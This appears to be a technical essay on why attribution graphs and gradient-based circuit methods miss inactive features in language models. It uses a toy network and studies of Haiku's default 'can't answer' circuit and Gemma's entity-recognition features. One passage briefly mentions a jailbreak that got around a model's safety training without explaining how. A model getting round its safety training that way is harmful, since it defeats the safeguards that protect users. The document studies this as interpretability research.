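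AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching, has a fix for each problem. Many of the missed components were attention queries and keys, the vectors that determine how strongly one position draws on another. When a head already attends almost entirely to one position, small changes to a query or key barely affect the attention weights, so the gradient can miss the effect of a larger change. AtP* therefore recalculates the attention weights exactly with the changed query or key and uses the gradient only from there on. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass, setting the gradient through a different layer to zero each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates.

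Neither remedy recovers K's effect. The exact recalculation covers only attention, and removing a layer from the backward pass can't make a zero gradient non-zero. Extending the attention fix to D would work. A researcher would recalculate D with K set to 0, find that it rises to 4, and multiply by −2, which gives the correct 8 points. Doing this for every feature that K might affect would take much more computation than one backward pass.

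These misses matter because researchers use the estimates to choose which components to test. Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect, then check the top of the list with real patching. This exposes overrated components, but K has an estimate of 0, so it ranks at the bottom and isn't patched. They therefore also propose patching random groups of the remaining components, which can detect K because it uses real interventions. The results put a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect the ranking missed.

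### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Two methods from 2017 solve the flat-region problem by accounting for the whole distance between the reference and the prompt. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which has nearly the same form as the small network. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1 and is flat beyond x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a gradient method gives x no credit for a change that x alone caused.

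Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. In the small network, K's gradient is 10 while K is below 0.8 and 0 above it. The average between 0 and 1 is 8, and K changes by 1, so K gets 8 points. The credits always add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness.

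In practice, a computer averages the gradient at a limited number of points, which introduces error. With five points at K = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, D is on at only the first three, and the estimate is 6. Sundararajan and colleagues used 20 to 300 points.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, avoids the averaging. Its rescale rule replaces each unit's slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Between the unknown and the known name, D's input falls by 5 (from 4 to −1) and its activation falls by 4, so the ratio is 0.8. Multiplying along the path gives K a credit of −5 × 0.8 × −2 = 8. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass, since every ratio comes from the two runs.

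Integrated gradients and the rescale rule differ from patching when a feature has two suppressors. If K and L can each silence D, both methods give 4 points to K and 4 to L, whereas noising gives each of them 0 and denoising gives each of them 8. Shrikumar and colleagues used nearly this case to show that changing one input at a time can miss a cause. The 4-point scores are useful for dividing up the total, but predicting what would happen if the network failed to recognise the name requires noising, which correctly gives no change.

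Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can assign different credit in two networks that compute the same function by different internal steps, because its ratios don't obey the chain rule of calculus. This is a serious objection for someone who wants to know which pixels of an image mattered, but a weaker one in circuit tracing, where the goal is to explain the internal steps. Shrikumar and colleagues reply that integrated gradients takes more computation and can still give misleading results.

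### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied these estimates to learned features instead of neurons or heads. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, estimated each feature's effect on the output, and kept the features and connections above a threshold. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons.

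Whether the method can give a silent feature credit on a given input depends on the data. For agreement, the researchers used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and each feature's score depends on how much its activation differs between the two. A plural-noun feature that is silent on "The teacher" can therefore get credit. For tasks without pairs, they estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. A feature that is already silent on an input scores 0 there and can get credit only from other inputs in the dataset on which it fires.

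They used the second approach in an automatic pipeline that found thousands of circuits, and also to remove a gender signal from a classifier meant to predict a person's profession. Comparing with zero did no harm for the classifier, since the aim was to find active features and delete them. Its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5% on balanced data. For the pipeline, missing inactive features is a real gap, because no one chose the behaviours in advance and some of them may depend on a feature that was off.

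Marks and colleagues found that plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They switched to integrated gradients with ten steps, which fixed most of the underestimation. Effects that start early pass through more thresholds, which may be why plain attribution patching underestimates them.

### Gradient-based circuit discovery since 2025

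Most recent work looks for circuits of attention heads and MLP layers and scores the connections between them. Edge attribution patching (EAP), a 2023 method by Syed and colleagues, multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at the next component's input. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. On the small network, with the known name as the clean prompt, the edge from D to O gets the full 8 points, but the edge from K to D gets 0 because D's slope is 0.

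This is the reverse of adding D to an attribution graph by hand, where the edge from K to D appears and the edge from D to O is zero. The token's edge to D also scores 0, since the token is the same on both prompts. If the circuit keeps only edges with non-zero scores, D has no inputs. Some circuit-discovery methods then delete any component that has no incoming edge, which removes D as well.

Haklay and colleagues found that methods can miss edges for a separate reason: when they sum an edge's scores over all token positions, positive and negative scores can cancel. Preventing this cancellation on the IOI task in GPT-2 small changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, whereas switching between subsets of the data changed 3.9%.

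The usual remedy for flat regions is EAP-IG, which averages the gradient along a line between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does. On the small network it recovers the 8 points for the edge from K to D. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *EAP-GP* that this line also runs through flat regions. On an IOI edge with five steps, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method instead chooses each step by following the gradient of the difference between the current output and the corrupted one. On GPT-2 models, they report improvements of up to 17.7% in faithfulness, a measure of how well the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour.

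This rule fails when a unit is fully silent. The path starts at the clean activation, where the gradient on the known name is exactly zero, so the method has no direction for its first step. Neurons in most language models use smooth functions such as GELU, whose slope below zero is usually small but not exactly zero. Transcoder features have hard thresholds, so their slope is zero whenever they are off. Good results on heads and layers may therefore not carry over to learned features.

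*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which takes as little compute as attribution patching but replaces gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers and other networks. On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, its correlation with real patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The coefficient for an activation function is its output divided by its input on the original prompt. For D on the known name that is 0 ÷ −1 = 0, so K gets 0, and on the unknown name it is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, so K gets 10. RelP reduces gradient noise in deep models but does not solve the threshold problem, so it makes the same errors here as attribution patching.

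#### Corrections to the estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. Its average error on the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. They add a term for curvature (how fast the gradient changes), which requires one more backward pass. In Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the path into five steps cut the error from 19.8% to 3.5% on the IOI task, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual recall.

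Zhang and Wang's derivation assumes that the output curves smoothly between the two values, and D's threshold violates this. O is a straight line on both sides of K = 0.8, so the curvature is zero at both ends. The estimate from the known name therefore stays at 0, and the one from the unknown name stays at 10. Their reliability score compares the curvature term with the estimate. For the unknown name the score is 0, which wrongly marks the estimate of 10 as trustworthy. The five-step version recovers 6 of the 8 points from the known name. Zhang and Wang leave the extra error from the thresholds of sparse autoencoders to future work.

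*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) takes a different approach that does not need smoothness. It relies on a few components carrying most of the error, and on each component's error being similar across prompts for the same task. The method actually patches a small set of components and uses earlier measurements to correct the estimates for the rest. If a researcher has patched K on a few known names, the 8-point correction carries over to the next name. But someone must have measured K, and there are no earlier measurements for a feature that matters on only one prompt.

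Benchmarks do not settle which of these methods suits silent features. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared ways of finding circuits on four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep performed best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark, where combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. Such a filter could discard a unit like D if only some of the reference prompts switch it on.

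EAP-IG is still in use. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) recovered its circuits with EAP-IG and tried EAP-GP only in a pilot. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still describes EAP as known to underestimate edges at flat points, even when those edges are causally important.

The usual test for these circuits can reveal that a silent unit is missing, whereas the completeness score was perfect for the attribution graph that left D out. The researcher keeps the circuit's edges at their clean values, sets every other edge to its corrupted value, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. If a circuit for the known name omits the edge from K to D, D receives K's corrupted value of 0 and fires. The score drops to −5, and the circuit's faithfulness is 0%. If the circuit includes both that edge and the one from D to O, its faithfulness is 100%.

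## Where has a silent feature been the explanation in a real model?

The three-unit network is a simplified version of a circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced why Haiku declines to name the sport of "Michael Batkin", an invented person, but answers the same question about Michael Jordan.

Without chat formatting, Haiku continues the text it receives. It completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess because such sentences almost always end with a sport. Fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, discourages such guesses. When a user asks "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word.", Haiku responds with an apology for not finding a record of him.

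### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for the first word of the apology. In this graph, features related to sports push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features fire when the assistant questions the premise of a request or admits that it lacks information.

The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that fire on almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so Haiku seems biased toward declining any question. A group of "unknown name" features also promotes declining. They get input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names, so they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

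If Haiku declines by default, something must switch that default off when it knows the answer. The researchers guessed that features for familiar people and answerable questions do this. To check, they built a graph for the Jordan question, which Haiku answers with "Basketball", and examined the inputs to the "can't answer" features. All of these features were inactive or weaker than on the Batkin question. "Known answer" and "known entity" features inhibited them, and features specific to Michael Jordan had activated those inhibitors.

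| Graph | What it shows | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batkin, traced from the apology | Conversation and "unknown name" features drive "can't answer" | That the defaults stayed on because nothing suppressed them |
| Jordan, traced from "Basketball" by default | Jordan features and the word "sport" both promote "Basketball" | Any "can't answer" feature that was fully off, and whatever turned it off |
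| Jordan, with the "can't answer" features added | Known-name features inhibit "can't answer" | How much that inhibition helped the answer |

Only the last graph contains the suppression, and the researchers could build it because they already knew from Batkin which silent features to add. Even that graph, as with D in the small network, does not connect the inhibition of a silent feature to the word "Basketball". The features that were only weakened would appear in a default graph, but with too little influence, like the half-suppressed D.

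### What happened when the researchers intervened

The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues a hypothesis, which they tested by changing features in Haiku itself.

| Question | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batkin's sport | Turn up "known answer" and "known entity" | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Jordan's sport | Turn down "known answer" | Haiku sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
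| Jordan's sport | Turn up "unknown name" | Apparently not enough to make Haiku decline |

The Batkin result is the cleanest, but it tests a "can't answer" feature that was already active. It shows that known-name features can silence that feature, and that Haiku then makes something up. Only the two Jordan interventions bear on whether the feature's silence mattered on the Jordan question. One worked only some of the time, and the other seems to have failed.

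The failure may occur because the known-name features, which are still active on the Jordan question when the researcher turns up "unknown name", keep suppressing "can't answer". Lindsey and colleagues did not offer this explanation. They reported that interesting effects required intervention strengths well above the features' original activations, and concluded that the features they had identified capture only part of the mechanism.

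### Hallucination as mistaken suppression

The circuit suggests one way a language model can hallucinate, or present invented information as fact. Known-name features can fire on a familiar name and keep the model from declining to answer, even when it lacks the particular fact.

Lindsey and colleagues found an example by asking Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku said it could not confidently name one.

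On the Batson question, none of the "known answer" features were active, and the "can't answer" features drove the reply. When the researchers turned up "known answer", the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features weakened and Haiku invented a paper. Stronger changes had a larger effect. On the Karpathy question, several of the known-name features from the Jordan question were already weakly active and inhibited both default groups. Turning them down substantially made "can't answer" and "unknown name" more active, and eventually Haiku declined.

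This is better evidence about missing activity than the Jordan interventions, because removing the inhibitors on the original prompt made Haiku decline to answer. An ordinary graph traced from the false title could show how "Karpathy" and deep learning led to a plausible guess, but it would not explain the error, which was guessing at all. However, this account rests on one question and on large changes to the features. Lindsey and colleagues also leave open whether Haiku has any deeper awareness of what it knows or simply guesses from how familiar a name is.

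### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found independent evidence earlier, in *Do I Know This Entity* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). They studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. Their method compares how often a feature fires on familiar and unfamiliar names, so it can find features that are silent on one group.

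They took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for facts about each. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. For each feature, they then computed

separation score = share of known entities on which it fires − share of unknown entities on which it fires,

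and the reverse for features that detect unknown entities. To find general features, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types of entity. The researchers excluded any feature that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

The best features fired almost exclusively on either known or unknown entities. The top "unknown" feature fired on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the non-existent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". In the 2-billion-parameter model, scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, "unknown" features fired more often and "known" features less often, as expected.

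Ferrando and colleagues then tested the chat version of the small model with 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature's direction to the residual stream made the model decline to answer almost every time, while adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, it declined much less often. They had learned these features from the base model, so fine-tuning seems to have reused an existing ability to recognise names.

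In Gemma, the "unknown" feature has the stronger effect, whereas turning up "unknown name" in Haiku apparently did not produce a refusal. The Gemma interventions were large, about twice the size of the residual stream. But ten random features at the same strength served as a control, and removing the direction from the weights gave the matching result without adding anything to the residual stream.

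The "unknown" feature also affects attention. When Gemma answers a factual question, certain heads in its later layers attend to the last token of the name and copy facts from it to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction at a known name, the heads attended to it less, and adding the "known" direction had the opposite effect. The "unknown" direction had a weaker effect in the 9-billion-parameter model.

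An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it would omit the "unknown" feature's effect on attention even on a prompt where the feature fires. On a known name the feature is inactive, which helps the attention heads retrieve the fact, and the graph omits both the feature and this effect.

### Replications

Later studies have consistently found that models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but have reached different conclusions about whether this distinction controls the models' output. Ferrando and colleagues reproduced both findings in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, though steering had weaker effects than in the small Gemma model.

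Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model tuned for reasoning. The best feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81 (the chance that it ranks a random pair of one known and one unknown entity in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing). Steering that one feature did not improve the model's choice of when to refuse. Deleting 200 features at once raised incorrect answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced correct ones from 8% to zero.

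Two groups tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and got opposite results. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found a feature that fired on 88% of invented names and on no real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused. The two groups used different features. The one that Galeone and colleagues amplified is in layer 22, while two of the important fact-copying heads in the earlier study are in layers 18 and 20. Amplifying a feature in layer 22 cannot affect heads in earlier layers, which may explain the different results, but neither group tested this.

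A model can also recognise a name without having a working way to decline. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) covers four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Simple measures of their internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly (AUROC of 0.95 or higher). Yet the models refused only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them obscure or invented. Both refusals came from the largest model.

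The main evidence for the suppression step, in which a known-name feature turns off a decline feature, still comes from Haiku. These replications mostly test recognition and steering, and researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Haiku's features. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports no default refusal in the base version of Gemma. That does not contradict the Haiku result, since Haiku also guesses a sport when the prompt has no chat formatting.

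### If "unknown name" is an active feature, is the graph really blind?

The evidence so far suggests that the problem might be smaller than it appears from the three-unit network. A model can represent its lack of knowledge about a name with an active feature, which a graph can show. The Batkin graph, for example, contains "unknown name" features.

Adding such a feature to the small network shows how far this goes. Let U mean "unknown name" and place it between K and D:

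U = max(0, 1 − K)

D = 4U

O = 3 − 2D

The answer's score is still 3 for a known name and −5 for an unknown one.

| | Known name (K = 1) | Unknown name (K = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active features | K | U, D |
| Edges in the graph | token→O: 3 | token→U: 1; U→D: 4; D→O: −8; token→O: 3 |

The graph for the unknown name is now much more useful, because its chain of causes starts with a feature that a researcher would label "unknown name". So the objection is right about declines, but the graph for the known name has not changed, because U and D are both silent there.

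The unknown-name graph also omits K, even though U is active because K is inactive. Haiku seems to work the same way, since its "unknown name" features are active for any name unless something suppresses them. An active feature can pass the effect of an inactive one on to the output, but the graph will not trace that effect back to the inactive feature.

The objection is harder to apply to hallucinations, because recognising a name is different from knowing a fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a chat model that was related to uncertainty and helped predict wrong answers, but its AUROC was only 0.73. In the Bielik models, correct and false answers about famous athletes were also much harder to tell apart than famous and invented names.

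*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025) reports a similar problem for hallucinations in which the model's internal state is specific to the subject of the question. Models trained to refuse on 1,000 such cases refused only 33% of new ones, because the states were too varied for the training to find a common pattern. The Karpathy answer may belong to this group, since Haiku recognised the subject and drew on real knowledge about him. If so, there may be no single "I don't know this fact" feature that a graph could display.

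*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found a clear direction for refusals in Qwen3-1.7B but no concentrated feature for invented answers. The model refused 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. It never refused any of 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that inventing an answer looks like the model's ordinary attempt to respond with a fact missing. The evidence is limited because it comes from one sparse autoencoder, and a different one might contain the feature.

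If this is right, Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite default from Haiku, and its silent features are harder to explain. In Haiku, a researcher who adds the "can't answer" feature to the graph finds strong positive inputs and stronger negative ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal feature may be silent on an obscure question because it has no strong positive inputs. Its incoming edges would then look like those of the irrelevant recipe feature, even though its silence explains why the model made up an answer.

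### How often do silent features matter?

No published study appears to have measured how often silent features are important in explaining a language model's output. The closest work, *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), searches systematically for suppressed features, but only those involved in refusing unsafe requests.

Lindsey and colleagues report seeing circuits that are on by default in several instances. Their two examples, "can't answer" and "unknown name", both belong to the circuit described here. They met the problem again in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, where the graph could not explain why the model did not start to refuse.

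These cases all involve a model declining or refusing, but that may reflect how researchers find them. A missing refusal is easy to notice because people know what the model should have done. If a silent feature determined which of two ordinary words a model chose, the graph would look complete and nobody would have a reason to search further. So we can't use the published cases to estimate how often silent features are the explanation.

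Measuring how often a silent feature is the explanation would require a random sample of prompts and a rule for which alternative prompts to compare them with. The rule is needed because switching to a prompt on a different subject would change thousands of features, almost any of which could seem to matter, while replacing only a name might change just a few.

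## Can a second prompt reveal what was silent in the first?

A second prompt can reveal a feature that was silent in the first if the feature is active on the second. To learn why a model answered one question, a researcher can run it on a similar question that it declines and look for features that are active only there. Ameisen and colleagues used such contrastive prompt pairs to find Haiku's "can't answer" features, comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about Michael Batkin, an invented person. They expect this strategy to be key to many future analyses. A second prompt narrows the search from hundreds of millions of silent features to a few thousand at most, but the features it reveals depend on the prompt the researcher chooses.

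### The procedure

The researcher first writes two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different behaviour. This difference determines what the researcher can find by comparing them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the sentence from the IOI task, in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to Mary. Replacing both names while keeping the pattern shows where the model represents the names. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" shows how the model tracks who receives the milk. Changing it to "Alice" removes the repeated name and shows which parts of the model depend on the repetition.

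Next, the researcher matches token positions between the two prompts, because each feature node belongs to one position. If "Jordan" is one token and "Batkin" is two, every later position shifts by one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, avoid the shift by replacing words only with similar ones that have the same number of tokens. Where no such word exists, the researcher can match positions by role, such as the last token of each name. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which compares attribution graphs across several phrasings of the same fact, sums each feature's scores over all positions. This removes the need for alignment but discards where in the prompt the feature acted.

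The researcher then lists every feature active on at least one prompt. Features active on the first prompt already have nodes in its graph, so the candidates are those active only on the second. A ten-token Haiku prompt has about 2,350 active features, so a second prompt of that length gives at most that many candidates, and usually fewer because the prompts share most of their words.

Each candidate also comes with a counterfactual activation, its value on the second prompt. The researcher needs this value from outside the first run to assign any credit to the candidate's silence, just as D's 8 points in the three-unit network depended on the 4. The researcher can then drop candidates with little credit. In a real model, this credit mixes two runs, since the activation comes from the second prompt and the frozen attention patterns come from the first.

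Finally, the researcher tests the remaining candidates in the original model by switching each one on in the first prompt and by ablating whatever seems to have suppressed it. These tests need a control, because a large enough change to almost any set of features can alter the output. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran a controlled test on Gemma-2-2B with prompts about state capitals. When they suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, the model named the second state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. The rate was 0.7% with random features matched in number and layer, and 4.2% with the most influential features in the graphs.

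### Why an absence needs a contrast

If a researcher used only the first prompt and counted a silent feature as a cause whenever switching it on would have changed the output, far too many features would qualify. For example, switching on a feature that strongly promotes the word "Copenhagen" would have stopped Haiku from answering "Basketball", so that feature's silence would count as a cause of the answer. So would the silence of every feature that promotes any other word.

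This problem is smaller for active features, because zero is an obvious alternative to their actual value. A silent feature is already at zero and could have taken any positive value. The first run gives no reason to pick one silent feature or one value over another.

The second prompt changes the question from "Why did Haiku answer?" to "Why did Haiku answer about Jordan but not about Batkin?" A "can't answer" feature can explain that difference, but the "Copenhagen" feature cannot, because it was presumably silent on both prompts. A feature that is silent on the first prompt is therefore relevant, relative to a given second prompt, if it fires on the second prompt and if giving it the same activation on the first moves the output toward the second prompt's output. The second condition is needed because, if the second prompt asked for a recipe, recipe features would fire on it, but most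 of them would not affect whether the model names a sport.

Someone could object that this makes the explanation depend on the researcher. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) accept this dependence in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, arguing that a component's importance varies with the input and with the altered input used for comparison. But once the researcher has chosen a pair of inputs, the effect is well defined, and they can compute it exactly by running the model.

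### Different second prompts, different silent features

A small addition to the three-unit network shows how much turns on the choice. As before, K means "name recognised" and D = max(0, 4 − 5K). Let Q mean "the question asks for private information", such as a home address, and let R be a second decline feature that responds to it:

R = 3Q

O = 3 − 2D − 2R

The researcher wants to explain why the network answers an ordinary question about a known person. Here K = 1 and Q = 0, both decline features are silent, and the answer's score O is 3.

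| Second prompt | D | R | O | Silent features found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown name, ordinary question | 4 | 0 | −5 | D |
| Known name, private question | 0 | 3 | −3 | R |
| Unknown name, private question | 4 | 3 | −11 | D and R |
| Another known name, ordinary question | 0 | 0 | 3 | None |

The network answered because D was off, compared with a prompt about an unknown name, and because R was off, compared with a prompt that asks a private question. Once the researcher adds D and R to the graph for the first prompt, it also shows that they were off for different reasons. D has incoming edges of +4 and −5, so something suppressed it, while R has no incoming edges because nothing promoted it.

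A second prompt with an unknown name and a private question differs from the first in two respects. Comparing the two prompts finds both features but does not show which change switched on which. In this network, the researcher can work that out from the weights. In a real model, where hundreds of candidates may have vague labels, it is easier to write more prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Replacing only "Nobel" and then only "Peace" shows which component depends on which word. They recommend narrow differences like these for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a hypothesized circuit.

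Two real words rarely differ in only one respect. Replacing "Jordan" with "Batkin" makes the name unfamiliar, but it also removes a link to basketball and swaps a common surname for a rare one. The researcher can repeat the comparison with several unknown names and keep the candidate features that recur. Ferrando and colleagues made a similar comparison across thousands of known and unknown entities in Gemma.

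#### Causes that both prompts share

In the pair that changes only the name, the token present in every prompt contributes +4 to D both times. If the researcher only subtracts one run from the other, this contribution cancels and the whole change in D is attributed to K. The comparison then doesn't show that D is on by default. In Haiku, the features that fire on almost any conversation with a user have the same role as the token, and they would also cancel between the Jordan and Batkin questions.

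Adding D to the graph restores the shared cause, because the graph includes all of D's incoming edges, not only those that changed between the prompts. The pair of prompts is therefore best used to choose which silent features to add, and the graph can then show why they were silent.

#### Causes silent on both prompts

A feature that is silent on both prompts never reaches the list of candidates. Comparing two known names is fairly harmless, since the output does not change and the researcher can see that the pair is not useful. Comparing a known name with an unknown one is more misleading. R is silent on both prompts and D accounts for all 8 points of the difference, so nothing suggests that a feature is missing. A researcher who concluded that the network answers whenever it recognises the name would be wrong about private questions.

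A feature with two suppressors can also stay hidden, if the second prompt removes only one of them.

### How far results depend on the pair and the ablation

Researchers have studied this dependence mainly in activation patching. Some of it is harmless, because different second prompts test different things. Zhang and Nanda showed this on the sentence about John and Mary in GPT-2 small. The model has three main "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. Changing only the second mention of John alters which name the model should pick, and patching then missed most of these heads. Changing the first "John" and "Mary" to other names alters the names the model has to copy, and almost every version of the technique then found all three heads.

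The way a researcher alters the prompt also matters. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One replaces the landmark with another landmark, and the other adds random noise to the numbers that represent it. With noise, patching gave a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with replacement.

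Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it would not normally reach. On ordinary prompts, the name mover heads in GPT-2 small gave 58% of their attention to the right name. Under noise, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words instead of adding noise where possible. This advice matters even more for silent features, because a feature that fires only on garbled input is weak evidence of what would have happened under a relevant change.

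#### The ablation is part of the question

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) rechecked a published circuit for the same task in GPT-2 small. The original work reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied how they ablated everything outside the circuit. They ablated whole components or single connections, substituted average values or values from another prompt, and did this at every token position or only some. Depending on these choices, the percentage recovered could go above 100% or below 0%.

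Miller and colleagues explain part of this with a tiny transformer whose program they knew in advance. At each position, it computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length. The connection therefore seems unnecessary when its values are replaced with those from another input, but essential when they are set to zero, which destroys the information. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation answer as correct when testing three search methods that copy values from other inputs, and all three fell short. When Miller and colleagues instead used the answer given by copying values, all three methods recovered it perfectly. They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

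The same thing happens with D's default. On the unknown-name prompt, replacing the token's +4 with its value from the known-name prompt leaves D on, because that value is also +4. Setting it to zero switches D off. A researcher should therefore use zero ablation on the conversation features to learn why Haiku declines by default, and copy activations between the prompts to learn what distinguishes Jordan from Batkin.

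Later work has tended to specify these choices explicitly. Mueller and colleagues assign each example in their benchmark a fixed counterfactual because they hold that the counterfactual largely defines the task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit only together with a stated rule for replacing everything outside it.

#### Rewording the same question

Results that change when the researcher only rewords the prompts are harder to excuse. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied subject–verb agreement with pairs such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". They built sentences from several templates and found the circuit of important connections in GPT-2 small for each sentence separately. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none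 between circuits from different groups.

Wu and colleagues also developed a new scoring method. It gave more stable circuits when they drew new sentences from the same template, but the circuits still differed between templates. They conclude that it may not be feasible to find one circuit that covers a task in all its phrasings.

Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary, the effects varied widely from one prompt to the next. The approximations that researchers normally use added further error.

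The scoring method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, ran two fast approximations to patching, EAP-IG and RelP, on the same prompt pairs. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For a given task, the two methods' circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

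Li and Subramani's results for individual neurons are less encouraging for anyone looking for a single silent feature. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLP blocks, depending on the method. They also report preliminary evidence that learned features do not solve this problem. A feature that explains one prompt pair may therefore play no part in a reworded version of that pair. Their main conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation, so the choice of ablation does not always change the result.

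#### When different circuits do the same job

Low overlap may overstate the problem, because two circuits can share few connections and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models on a copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only in one frequency range's circuit also worked on tokens from the other ranges. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

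*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) also supports this. It studies how protein language models, which are trained on amino acid sequences, detect repeated segments. It compares several ways of altering the sequence and finds that the choice of method affects the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

These results support the existence of a stable mechanism more than they support naming the features in it. Makou and colleagues did not test individual features within a component. Related features in Haiku also seem to divide up cases, as the "during" prompts showed, so it is probably safer to say that the "can't answer" features were silent as a group than to base the explanation on one of them. None of these studies reports separately on features that were silent on the first prompt, so it is unclear how much a list of silent candidates would change with the wording.

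### Using several pairs

The most direct remedy is to repeat the comparison with several phrasings. *Circuit-Diff* gives each feature a score for each phrasing, scaled by the median score for that prompt. It discards any feature that goes up under some phrasings and down under others, then combines the remaining scores s over m phrasings:

combined score = (average of s^ρ)^(1/ρ)

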